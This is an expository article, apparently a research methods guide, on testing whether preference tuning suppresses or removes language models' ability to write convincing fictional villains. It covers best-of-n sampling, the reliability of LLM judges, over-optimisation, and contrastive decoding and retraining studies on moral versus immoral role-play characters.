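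It is best to run the plain prompt first, then each guided version, and report the number of passes for each separately. Giving the base model the same guidance is difficult with Gacha Decoding, which relies on the model following instructions. In tests on Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, Gacha's diversity rose with the models' ability to follow instructions, so a base model would start at a disadvantage. One solution is to draw a set of plans in advance and give the same plans to both the tuned and base models.

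### Whole scenes or single turns

Sampling can also work on smaller units than a scene. Suppose Maeve speaks 18 times, and each turn stays in character with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. The whole scene succeeds with probability

0.8^18 ≈ 1.8%.

Now suppose the model writes four versions of each turn, and a perfect judge keeps one that is in character whenever there is one. A turn fails only if all four versions fail, so the whole scene succeeds with probability

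(1 − 0.2⁴)^18 ≈ 97%.

This takes 72 turns of writing, as much as four complete scenes. Drawing four complete scenes gives only a 7% chance that at least one succeeds, and raising that chance to 97% takes about 196 complete scenes.

The 97% success rate is partly due to the judge, who chooses 18 times which version the model will build on. With the same model, the rate falls back to 1.8% if the judge picks at random, and is about 33% if the judge picks a good version nine times out of ten when the four include both good and bad ones.

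Beirami and colleagues proved a limit on how far selection can shift a model's output distribution. Choosing the best of 196 scenes can shift it by a KL divergence of at most 4.3. Choosing the best of four candidates for a single turn can shift it by at most 0.64, but over 18 turns the total can reach 11.5. Returning a one-in-10,000 scene every time requires only 9.2, so turn-by-turn selection can assemble scenes that the model would almost never write unaided.

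Turns in a real scene are not independent. If the opening determined whether the whole scene stayed in character, 80% of scenes would succeed without any selection. A judge who sees one turn at a time may also approve 18 good lines that don't form a plan. It is therefore better to measure a model on whole scenes, although a writer who only wants a good scene has good reason to choose turn by turn.

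### Prompting a base model fairly

A base model continues documents, so it might respond to the command "Write a scene in which Maeve tries to deceive Erawan" with a list of other writing exercises. West and Potts gave their base model text without the markers that divide a chat into turns. They note that base models often need an instruction worded as part of a context.

The prompt for Maeve could look like the start of a chapter, with a title, a list of characters with their profiles, a short summary of the scene, and an opening sentence in which she reaches the tower. The profiles and summary should contain exactly what the tuned model receives. The opening sentence also needs care, because a polished one makes polished prose more likely. The fairest comparison tests each model with the instruction and, separately, with the chapter opening, and reports all four results.

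The researcher will need some trial and error to find a format that works, and should do this with a villain who isn't in the test. Otherwise the base model gets several uncounted attempts at Maeve. The researcher should allow the same amount of trial and error for the tuned model.

If the villain is a famous character, a base model may also have seen the original novel in training and could reproduce part of it, so any scene that passes needs to be checked against the book. Changing the names and setting, or inventing new villains, makes copying less likely.

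Some base-model outputs will still include an author's note or start a second chapter. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, which is sensible for comparing finished poems but doesn't show how many unusable outputs each model produced. A test of villains should report passes both as a share of all samples and as a share of usable scenes. If a base model produces 300 outputs, of which 150 are usable scenes and 6 pass, its pass rate is 2% of all samples and 4% of usable scenes. A writer can use the 2% rate to estimate how many samples to draw, but the 4% rate is a better measure of how well the model writes Maeve once it is telling the story.

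## Selecting the convincing villains from the samples

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 samples of Maeve's scene, and 10 of them meet the pass mark. An automatic judge scores all 1,000. It passes 80% of the convincing scenes and wrongly passes 10% of the other 990, so the researcher gets 8 convincing scenes and 99 unconvincing ones.

A researcher who trusted this judge would report a pass rate of 10.7% when the true rate is 1%. The judge is still useful as a filter. At 400 words a scene, it cuts the reading from 400,000 words to about 43,000, and about one in 13 of the 107 scenes it passed is good, compared with one in 100 in the whole batch.

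### How accurate the judge has to be

The table shows what different judges would return from the same 1,000 samples.

| Convincing scenes caught | Other scenes wrongly passed | Convincing scenes returned | Unconvincing scenes returned | Share of returned scenes that are convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

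Catching every good scene barely improves the list of scenes the judge passes, while cutting the share of bad scenes it passes to 1% makes nearly half of the list good. A writer who needs only one good Maeve scene should therefore use a strict judge, even if it rejects half of the good scenes. A researcher who wants to know how often the model succeeds needs to keep more of the good scenes, which requires a more lenient judge and more reading.

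The number of scenes a judge passes is also a poor measure for comparing two models. If the base model writes 10 convincing Maeves in 1,000 samples and the tuned model writes none, the judge in the top row will pass about 107 scenes from the base model and 100 from the tuned model. Chance alone often moves these counts by ten or more, so comparing them would not reveal the test's most important result, that the tuned model wrote no convincing Maeves.

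### Reading the shortlist blind

People therefore need to read the scenes the judge passes, and they make mistakes too. A reader who recognises 90% of convincing scenes and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest would accept about 7 good scenes and 5 bad ones from the shortlist of 107. If the model had written no convincing villains, the shortlist would contain 100 scenes, and the same reader would still accept about 5 of them.

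Requiring two readers to agree fixes most of this problem. If their mistakes are independent, they accept between 6 and 7 good scenes, and a bad one gets through only about once in every four shortlists. In practice both readers will wrongly accept some scenes, so it makes sense for them to discuss the accepted scenes after recording their verdicts separately.

The readers should not know which model wrote a scene or what score the judge gave it. The simplest way to do this is to mix the shortlists from both models with some scenes that the judge rejected and some scenes by novelists. Readers who know that every scene has passed a filter will expect good ones.

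The novelists' scenes can also be used to estimate how many good scenes the judge misses. In the example, only 2 of the 893 rejected scenes are good, so a random sample of 100 would usually include neither. If the researcher gives the judge 50 accomplished scenes by novelists and it passes 40, its estimated pass rate for such scenes is roughly 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Applying this estimate to the model's scenes assumes that the judge treats human and machine writing alike, which many judges don't.

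### How well judges recognise a good story

*StoryAlign* tested judges on 1,133 sets of four stories, one preferred and three rejected, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Each set is also labeled with the quality that most separated the preferred story from the others, which was characterization in 215 sets.

| Judge | All sets | Characterization sets |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | 75.0% | 71.6% |
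| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Grok-3 | 62.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| WQRM | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 14.9% | 9.3% |

StoryReward-Qwen is the study's own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. GPT-4o was the best of the existing judges. Newer general-purpose models may do better, since those in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

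The bottom rows are more alarming. One judge picks the best-characterised story only 9.3% of the time, which is much worse than chance, so its rankings must tend to contradict those of the people who checked the labels. Anyone who used it to choose among a hundred versions of Maeve could easily end up with a below-average one. A judge can also score low because it was built for a different purpose. WQRM, from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), bases its rewards on edits to writing, so it may have learned little about plot or character.

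Four language models helped create the labels by scoring the machine-written stories. Where their scores differed strongly (230 sets), people ranked the stories. Where their scores mostly agreed (394 sets), people checked the ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. In the other 509 sets, the preferred story was human-written and people confirmed that it was the best. A judge that tends to score stories as those four models did therefore has an advantage in the 394 sets where their scores mostly agreed, about a third of the total.

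The existing judges did significantly worse when the preferred story was human-written. *StoryAlign* also tested a common method of scoring stories with a language model, which picked the preferred story in 94% of the sets where every story was machine-written but only 54% of the sets with a human-written winner. The way the labels were made probably inflated the 94%. Still, a judge that favors machine prose could underrate a base model, whose villains may read more like the novels it learned from and less like a chatbot's fiction.

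Popularity is also a doubtful guide to character. StoryReward was trained partly on pairs of human-written stories in which the one with more readers counted as better. Replacing those pairs with other data lowered its overall accuracy from 75.0% to 73.9% but raised its accuracy on characterization from 71.6% to 78.6%. The rise amounts to about 15 stories across 215 sets.

The other large test of fiction judges, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), compares judges' choices with readers' votes. It uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a shared prompt and readers vote. Each pair has a clear difference in votes, and the winner is always the later post, so it hadn't had longer to collect them. The pairs are also balanced so that longer stories don't win more often. Compared with the 50% expected by chance, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,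 agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models trained on other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. One winner was about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. So a judge trained on these votes could prefer a funny Maeve to a frightening one.

### Why a good judge can still pick the wrong scene

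A judge might give every Joffrey scene 80 points and every Roger of Conté scene 40. If the model writes Joffrey better, these scores will correlate well with the true quality of the scenes. But the judge can't help choose the best of a hundred Roger scenes, because it gives them all the same score.

Landesberg (2026) measured this problem in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

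The study expresses the value of a judge as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5 captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. One cause of this low accuracy was that it used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

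If scores and quality both follow normal distributions, the gain from selection has a simple form:

gain in true quality ≈ r × m × σ

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality among samples of the same scene, m is how many standard deviations above average the best of n draws is expected to be (2.51 for n = 100), and σ is the spread of true quality between samples. On average, the scene the judge picks is m standard deviations above average in score but only r × m standard deviations above average in true quality. The table uses Moral RolePlay's average villain score of 2.62 and the guessed spread of 0.5 from the earlier section on sample sizes.

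| Correlation within a scene | Expected quality of the pick from 100 | Samples a perfect judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 2.96 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.42 | 3.15 | About 4 |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | About 16 |
| 1.00 | 3.87 | 100 |

A better judge can help more than a much larger batch. With a correlation of 0.27, drawing 100 samples works about as well as drawing two or three and choosing perfectly. Landesberg measured the first three correlations for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, using a smaller set of 500 prompts for the last two models. The tests used ordinary chat questions, and judging villains may be harder.

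In most of these tests the answers came from differently configured models, which makes them easier to tell apart than repeated samples from one model. Landesberg also ran a pilot closer to the villain test, with four samples from the same model for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was strong, at 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to establish the exact recovery rate, but it is a good reason to distrust the overall correlation.

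Including easy cases in a test makes a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Crude villains are useful for checking the pass mark, but rejecting them is only weak evidence that a judge works well. The judge also needs testing on near misses, such as a version of Maeve who schemes well for a page and then gives away the key.

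Several remedies have been tried, with mixed results:

- **Comparing scenes in pairs.** On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better cut ties from about 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when judges compared every pair among four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 run had only 40 prompts.
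- **Averaging repeated scores.** With five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.
- **Asking the judge to reason first.** This lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% in one of Landesberg's tests. Fein and colleagues found something similar with fiction, where a reward model trained to explain its choice agreed with readers 72% of the time, less than one that simply chose.

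No method wins everywhere, so the researcher has to try the judge on a few dozen Maeves that people have already ranked.

### What people think of the selected stories

Two studies had people evaluate stories that a judge had picked from a large batch. In its experiment with 16 stories per premise, *StoryAlign* had two annotators independently rank all 16, and a senior annotator settled any differences. The researchers then compared the reward models' picks in pairs. The model whose pick the annotators had ranked higher won, and picking the same story counted as a tie. The study's own StoryReward models picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of comparisons.

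This makes StoryReward a better selector than the other judges. But the comparison doesn't show how much selection helped, because it didn't include a randomly chosen story. Without one, a wide lead over the other judges could just mean that some of them chose worse than chance.

Fein and colleagues used larger batches, generating 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Their trained reward model picked the best and worst stories, and 10 to 13 crowd-workers compared each pair. The workers preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with Reddit's votes 73% of the time, did no better than chance in this test.

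The best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, so 57% to 41% is a small advantage. The advantage over an ordinary story would probably be even smaller. The gap is small partly because individual readers' judgments vary more than vote totals. The crowd-workers also weren't expert readers of fiction, and novelists or editors might have seen a larger difference or none at all.

### Over-optimisation

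A larger batch gives a judge more chances to find a good scene, but also more chances to overrate a bad one. Selecting so strongly for the judge's score that true quality suffers is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it using a second "gold" reward model in place of costly human ratings, and found it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For the same KL divergence from the original model, best-of-n tended to produce more improvement and more over-optimisation.

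The normal formula above doesn't predict this, because in that formula the gain keeps rising slowly with n. Quality falls when the judge makes its worst mistakes at the top of its ranking. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 scenes are convincing and 5 are traps, in which Maeve explains her entire plan in a beautiful monologue. The judge ranks traps first, convincing scenes next and everything else last.

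| Samples drawn | Chance that the top-ranked scene is convincing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

This judge misplaces only five scenes in a thousand, and it is very helpful for selecting from up to about 50 samples. With 1,000 samples, it almost always selects a monologue. A researcher who read only the scene it selected would conclude that the model can't write Maeve, although the batch contains about 50 good versions of her.

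Reading a shortlist solves the problem here. The judge's top 20 from 1,000 samples would contain about 5 monologues and 15 convincing scenes, which a reader would quickly tell apart. This fails if monologues are common enough to fill the shortlist, in which case the judge needs replacing.

In a later study, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a very small model, with 270 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a separate sentiment classifier to determine whether each continuation was positive. They then trained a reward model on simulated choices between two continuations, with the option of rejecting both, so that it learned which continuations were acceptable as well as which were better.

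On 1,000 test prompts, the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model selected and approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, mostly on prompts where the model rarely wrote anything acceptable. Average true quality also rose over that range, so this was not over-optimisation in the full sense. Sentiment in film reviews is a much simpler target than a convincing schemer, but a prompt for a villain the model rarely gets right is hard in the same way.

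Rho and Lee respond by raising the bar as the batch grows. They collect the reward model's scores on hard prompts and let F(x) be the share that fall at or below x, with zero as the usual pass mark. For a batch of N, they choose a higher pass mark τ so that

F(τ)^N = F(0).

The left side is the chance that all N scores stay below the new mark, and the right side is the chance that a single score stays below the old one. In their experiment, τ rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. Drawing the 32 samples in two batches of 16 and stopping early if one cleared the mark reduced wrong approvals from 210 to 63. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

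The same reasoning applies to Maeve. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of bad scenes would need a much stricter threshold, one that only about one bad scene in 950 clears, to keep the chance of passing any of 100 bad scenes at 10%. Most judges would also reject many good scenes at that threshold, which is another reason to let people make the final decision.

### Judges made for role-play

A judge trained on role-play should be better than one trained on general chat or short stories. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built one from Qwen2.5-7B. They used just under 5,000 expert-labelled pairs of replies for each of two qualities, then added pairs that the model helped to select. One quality is consistency with the character's identity and background. The other, attractiveness, covers emotional expression, style and how engaging the character is to talk to.

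ChARM changes how the reward model learns from each pair of replies. Ordinary training pushes the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's and treats every pair alike. ChARM also takes into account which reply the model itself would be more likely to write. It requires a wider gap between the two scores if that is the preferred reply and a smaller one if it is the rejected reply, which reduces the damage from doubtful labels.

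| Reward model | Consistency, familiar characters | Consistency, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChARM | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |

The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with human labels, so chance is 50%. With ordinary training, the judge was close to chance on characters it hadn't seen. ChARM was clearly better, but it was still wrong about new characters more than a third of the time. An invented villain, the safest kind for a fair test, would always be new to the judge.

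Neither quality covers strategy, and Fang and colleagues name plot development among the things their reward model leaves out. The way it scores character attractiveness could also work against Maeve. They made some of the poorer training replies by removing actions, tone and expressions from a character's lines. A model trained on such pairs may give higher scores to visible emotion, and so rate a snarling Maeve above one who smiles and gives nothing away. This is an inference from the training data, not a finding.

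### Does the judge dislike villains?

Most language-model judges are tuned models too, so they may share the weakness the test is meant to detect. A model that tends to make the ethical choice for its character, as most models did in the dilemmas of Lai and colleagues, might also give high marks to a Maeve who repents in the last line and low marks to one whose cruelty is effective.

This would distort the comparison between models as well as the choice of the best sample. If the tuned model writes gentle villains and the base model writes menacing ones, a judge that marks down menace will score the tuned model higher and hide the ability it lost in tuning.

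The main results of *StoryAlign*, *LitBench* and *ChARM* don't separate villains from other characters, so they can't show whether judges have this bias. A researcher can test for it using scenes by novelists before showing the judge any samples.

One way to check the judge is to compare how often it passes villain scenes and hero scenes. Suppose the researcher collects 40 accomplished scenes of each kind by the same authors, changes the names, and matches the lengths. If the judge passes 36 of the hero scenes and 24 of the villain scenes, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 48. The hero scenes are essential because many judges mark down human writing in general. Such a judge would pass few scenes of either kind, whereas a large gap suggests that the judge marks down villains in particular.

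In the other check, someone rewrites each villain scene so that the villain confesses or relents, but changes nothing else. *StoryAlign* created flawed training stories in a similar way, by having a model alter a character's motives or the ending of a human-written story. The judge then compares the original villain scene with the altered one, in both orders, because language models can favour a text for its position. If the judge often prefers the altered version, it shouldn't be used to select the samples.

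A judge that fails these checks can still be used to answer narrower questions, such as whether Maeve tells Erawan what she wants, whether she reveals where the key is, and what she gets in return. The answers are in the text, so the judge's taste matters less. Human readers can decide whether Maeve is frightening.

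## Telling a suppressed ability from a lost one

When the readers have checked the shortlists, the researcher knows how many convincing villains each model wrote, but not why the tuned model's count is low. A suppressed ability is one the model still has but seldom uses. A lost one doesn't appear in any realistic number of samples, and no change to the prompt or sampling brings it back. Refusals can look like either, so the researcher has to separate them out first.

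Suppose a tuned model refuses to write Maeve's scene in 40% of its outputs, and 2% of the remaining scenes are convincing. Its overall pass rate is 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%. The researcher should report both rates, as with a base model's unusable outputs. The refusals raise the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one convincing scene from 149 to 249.

Reporting only the overall rate can hide what tuning did. If the base model never refuses and writes a convincing Maeve 1.2% of the time, its overall rate matches the tuned model's, even though tuning made the model refuse often and improved the scenes it did write.

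The 2% pass rate among finished scenes can also mislead, because refusals may not be random. If the model tends to refuse when a scene would have turned dark, the scenes it finishes are the tame ones, and 2% understates its ability. If adding a line saying the scene is fiction reduces refusals, the researcher can check whether the pass rate changes.

### Moral and immoral characters compared

The most detailed evidence on suppression comes from Jun and colleagues, who first posted their study in January 2026 and have since revised it. They profiled 211 characters, some famous and some invented, using 28 fields such as goals, moral principles, skills and relationships. Five models played the characters: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B, Mistral-Small, OLMo-3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

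They used two benchmarks. In CoSER, one model plays every character in a scene over many turns, and a judge deducts points for flaws in character fidelity, storyline quality and anthropomorphism (how human the characters seem). In PersonaGym, the model answers one question in character and gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of five rubrics.

On CoSER, moral characters outscored immoral ones with all five models, by 5.89 to 9.22 points on average. Yi and colleagues found the same direction in their villain scores. The 9.22 gap is doubtful because it comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores are listed as 44.82 and 35.60 in one place but as 42.82 and 37.60 in the detailed breakdown. The component scores average to the second pair, which would make DeepSeek's gap 5.22 and the largest gap 8.40.

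The PersonaGym results are much weaker evidence. Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.36 points lower overall, but almost all of that came from the Toxicity Control rubric, where they trailed by 1.22 to 1.88 points. If characters score higher on that rubric for avoiding toxic language, as its name suggests, a villain may lose points for speaking in character. On the other four rubrics, no difference exceeded 0.14 points in either direction. Averaged over those four, the gap is at most 0.08 points, and immoral characters score slightly higher with two of the models.

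### Flipping a character's morality

Villains and heroes differ in more than morality, so Jun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the character profiles with the opposite morality but the same length, detail and style. Two models then played the rewritten characters on CoSER.

| Model | Moral characters | The same, rewritten as immoral | Immoral characters | The same, rewritten as moral |
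|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 15.89 | 29.66 | 33.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.82 | 24.93 | 35.60 | 37.39 |

The scores moved in the expected directions, but heroes rewritten as villains scored far worse than the original villains. If only morality had changed, the two groups should have scored about the same. The rewriting itself probably also lowered the scores, perhaps by making the characters less coherent.

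A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let m be the cost of being immoral and c the cost of being rewritten, and assume that c is the same in both directions. For Qwen3-235B,

m + c = 22.17 and m − c = 3.47,

so m is about 12.8 and c about 9.4. On this estimate, morality explains a little over half of the drop. The assumption is shaky, since a tuned model may write good profiles of moral people and crude ones of immoral people. DeepSeek's result is also less secure than it looks. If its immoral characters really started at 37.60, making them moral lowered their score by 0.21 points.

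Jun and colleagues also changed single fields. Giving a moral character an immoral goal lowered scores by 12.11 points with Qwen3-235B and 14.70 with DeepSeek. Some of that drop may come from contradiction, because a kind and honest person with a cruel goal is hard to play consistently. But the opposite edit also produces a contradictory character, and it raised scores slightly, by 0.33 and 1.15 points.

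As the number of immoral characters in a scene grew, scores fell most for fields about goals and moral principles, and stayed fairly stable for personality traits such as extraversion. That pattern would fit a model that can imitate a villain's manner but portrays the villain's goals less accurately.

### Before and after preference tuning

The comparison of training stages used OLMo-3.1-32B, in which direct preference optimization (DPO) followed SFT. DPO is a form of preference tuning that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Jun and colleagues later added a version that had also gone through RLVR.

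| Version | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Storyline quality, immoral | Average score, moral | Average score, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.88 | 13.44 | 26.66 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 39.95 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| After RLVR | 15.24 | 7.58 | 42.72 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

After DPO, fidelity for immoral characters nearly halved, but their average score rose from 15.37 to 17.79 because storyline quality improved by more than 13 points. Anyone who tracked only the average would have concluded that DPO helped.

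Jun and colleagues give the gap between the two averages after SFT as 4.53, but 19.70 − 15.37 is 4.33, and the component gaps also average to 4.33. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because the gap grows to 7.63 after DPO. The fidelity gap grows more, from 2.44 points after SFT, which was not statistically significant, to 9.66 after DPO.

RLVR barely changed fidelity for immoral characters. This fits the expectation that preference tuning harms the portrayal of villains more than training on mathematics and code does, but the result comes from only one model, and most of the loss of fidelity happened before RLVR.

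The earliest model version in the comparison had already gone through SFT, so the comparison can't show what SFT did to the base model. Most models in the study also ran at a temperature of 0, so the fall in fidelity doesn't show whether convincing villains disappeared or only became rarer.

### Recovering the villain without retraining

Jun and colleagues then tried to bring the villains back with contrastive decoding, which changes how software picks each token and leaves the model's weights alone. They adapted a method from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. At every step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with a prompt for the wanted character and once with a default prompt, such as one that describes a helpful assistant. The software combines the two sets of scores:

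z = z(character) + α × (z(character) − z(default)).

At α = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A higher α favours tokens that are more likely under the character's prompt than under the default prompt, and penalises those that are less likely.

Dong and colleagues also tested a role other than a villain, telling Qwen-2.5-14B to play a student who struggles with mathematics. With the prompt alone, the model still answered 91% of school-level problems correctly. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2, so it could evidently play a weak student, but the ordinary prompt hadn't been enough. Strong settings also did some general damage. When the same model played a good student, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90% at α = 1 and to 75.5% at α = 2.

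For villains, Jun and colleagues replaced the default prompt with a copy of the character's own profile that omits the immoral fields, which a classifier identifies. In the case of Moriarty, the criminal mastermind from the Sherlock Holmes stories, the copy omits his goal of running a criminal empire but keeps his emotional self-control. The difference between the scores from the full profile and those from the copy is what the immoral fields contribute, and α = 1 doubles it.

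In an invented example, Maeve's next words will be either a lie or the truth. The model assigns the lie a probability of 30% with her full profile and 10% with the cleaned-up one. With α = 1, the probability of the lie rises to 62%.

Jun and colleagues tested the method on two models. In the table, the fidelity scores come from the automatic judge. The human ratings run from 1 to 5 and combine fidelity with the quality of the dialogue.

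| Model and characters | Fidelity, ordinary decoding | Fidelity, contrastive decoding | Human rating, ordinary decoding | Human rating, contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, immoral | 6.39 | 14.38 | 2.69 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, moral | 11.39 | 13.91 | 3.19 | 3.56 |
| Mistral-Small, immoral | 15.78 | 24.38 | 3.39 | 3.47 |
| Mistral-Small, moral | 27.12 | 26.22 | 3.63 | 3.68 |

The automatic judge's scores for immoral characters caught up with those for moral ones on Qwen3-8B and nearly did so on Mistral-Small. Human raters saw much less improvement. On Mistral-Small, their ratings rose by only 0.08 points for immoral characters and 0.05 for moral ones. Only one person rated each sample, and the raters saw a fifth of the characters, so differences this small could easily be noise.

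The choice of fields matters. On Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the average score for immoral characters from 18.88 to 22.57, but the average reached only 19.23 when the second prompt omitted fields chosen at random. Simply instructing the model to stay in character raised it to 19.70 and lowered the average for moral characters by about a point and a half. The full method's gain is therefore unlikely to come just from a more forceful prompt.

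Jun and colleagues also checked whether more faithful villains produced more harmful text. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies unsafe content, flagged 0.30% of the immoral characters' lines from Qwen3-8B under ordinary decoding and 0.69% under contrastive decoding. For Mistral-Small, the rate rose from 0.22% to 0.50%. Both rates more than doubled but stayed low. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that the check would miss persuasion that builds up over a long conversation, because Llama Guard 4 classified one line at a time, with the earlier turns as context.

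### How far recovery points to suppression

Contrastive decoding can only amplify a difference that the model already computes. If the immoral fields in Maeve's profile had no effect on the model's scores, the two sets of scores would be equal, the term in brackets would be zero, and the output wouldn't change. The method also adds no training examples, so any improvement must draw on something the model had learned but wasn't fully using. This is a good reason to call the ability suppressed rather than lost.

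Research on the assistant persona supports this reading in general terms. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) shifted the internal activity of three tuned models away from their usual assistant character, and the models took on other roles more fully. The researchers conclude that tuning ties a model only loosely to the assistant character. But stronger shifts often made the models mystical and theatrical, so they would be the wrong fix when Maeve already shouts.

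Contrastive decoding can recover a villain that even a patient writer would not find by ordinary sampling. Suppose Maeve's scene contains ten independent choices like the one in the example, and she has to lie every time. At 30% per choice, about one scene in 170,000 succeeds, so nobody would read enough drafts to see that the model still had the knowledge. At 62%, about one in 113 succeeds.

Jun and colleagues also haven't shown one model losing fidelity and regaining it, because they measured the drop after DPO in OLMo and the recovery in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small. The obvious next experiment is to run contrastive decoding on OLMo before and after DPO. If it helps much more afterwards, it is probably undoing what DPO did. If it helps equally at both stages, it is a general aid to playing villains, and we learn little about tuning from its success.

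A model can also recover its score without writing a convincing villain. With contrastive decoding, Qwen3-8B reached a fidelity of 14.38 for immoral characters, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 25.73 without it. Amplifying Maeve's wish for power may give her the right goals, but she could still be bad at pursuing them.

### Retraining a model to side with its character

Retraining is weaker evidence of suppression, because it can teach an ability that the model never had. An example is *RoleCDE*, a set of dilemmas that Lai and colleagues published in June 2026.

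Lai and colleagues started with 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people. GPT-4o expanded each into a full profile and wrote a scenario and the conflicting values. Removing faulty cases left 7,957 characters, each with an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma. A judge sorted every answer by whether it took the character's side or the ethical side, and by whether it weighed the alternatives. The main score is the share of answers that took the character's side, whether or not they weighed the alternatives.

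That share varied little with the difficulty of the dilemma, but it did vary with the type of character. GPT-4.1, which sided with its characters more often than any other model, did so in 70% of dilemmas about sports and 46% of those about caring professions.

To change this behaviour, Lai and colleagues retrained two small models on answers that took the character's side. One method was SFT, and the other was DPO with those answers as the preferred ones. The ranges in the table cover eight types of character.

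| Model | Share siding with the character, before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6–15% | 80–89% | 71–82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9–24% | 55–71% | 52–74% |

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed these figures. Retraining had modest side effects on four general tests, the largest a 3.3-point drop on a set of graduate-level science questions. None of those tests measured whether the models had become more willing to help with harmful requests, the side effect a developer would worry about most.

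The size of the change is hard to interpret because, in the published prompts, option A is always the ethical choice and option B is always the character's. A model that learned only to answer B would score 100%. Swapping the options in half of the dilemmas would show whether this happened.

Even with that fixed, the result would show that a model can learn to pick the selfish option, which is far easier than writing a page of scheming. Retraining on a handful of villain scenes would be better evidence of suppression if the model could then write other villains well again, since so few examples can't teach much craft.

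### What each pattern of results means

The next table lists the patterns of results that a test of villain writing could produce once the researcher has set refusals aside and readers have confirmed every pass.

| Result | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model starts behind the base model and catches up at large k | Suppressed: convincing villains became rarer, but the ability survives | Report both pass rates, to show how much rarer |
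| The tuned model stays below the base model | Lost, or too rare for this number of samples | Try guided prompts, then contrastive decoding |
| Both models fail | No evidence about tuning | Check the prompt and the pass mark, or test a stronger pair of models |
| The models fail with heroes too | A problem with the scene, the pass mark or general writing skill | Fix the scene before testing villains in it |
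| The tuned model succeeds only with guided prompts | The ability is there, but the model doesn't use it by default | Give the base model the same guidance |

Here is an invented data set with 300 outputs in each cell. For the guided prompts, the model listed possible plans for the villain and a random number generator picked one. The hero versions keep the setting and length but replace the villain with a good character who also has something to hide.

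| Scene | Base model, villain | Tuned model, villain | Tuned model, guided villain | Tuned model, hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maeve at the tower | 12 | 4 | 30 | 33 |
| Roger of Conté at court | 9 | 0 | 21 | 27 |
| A blackmailer at a wedding | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| A poisoner at a banquet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are passes. The tuned model refused 120 of the 300 plain prompts for Roger and none of the others.

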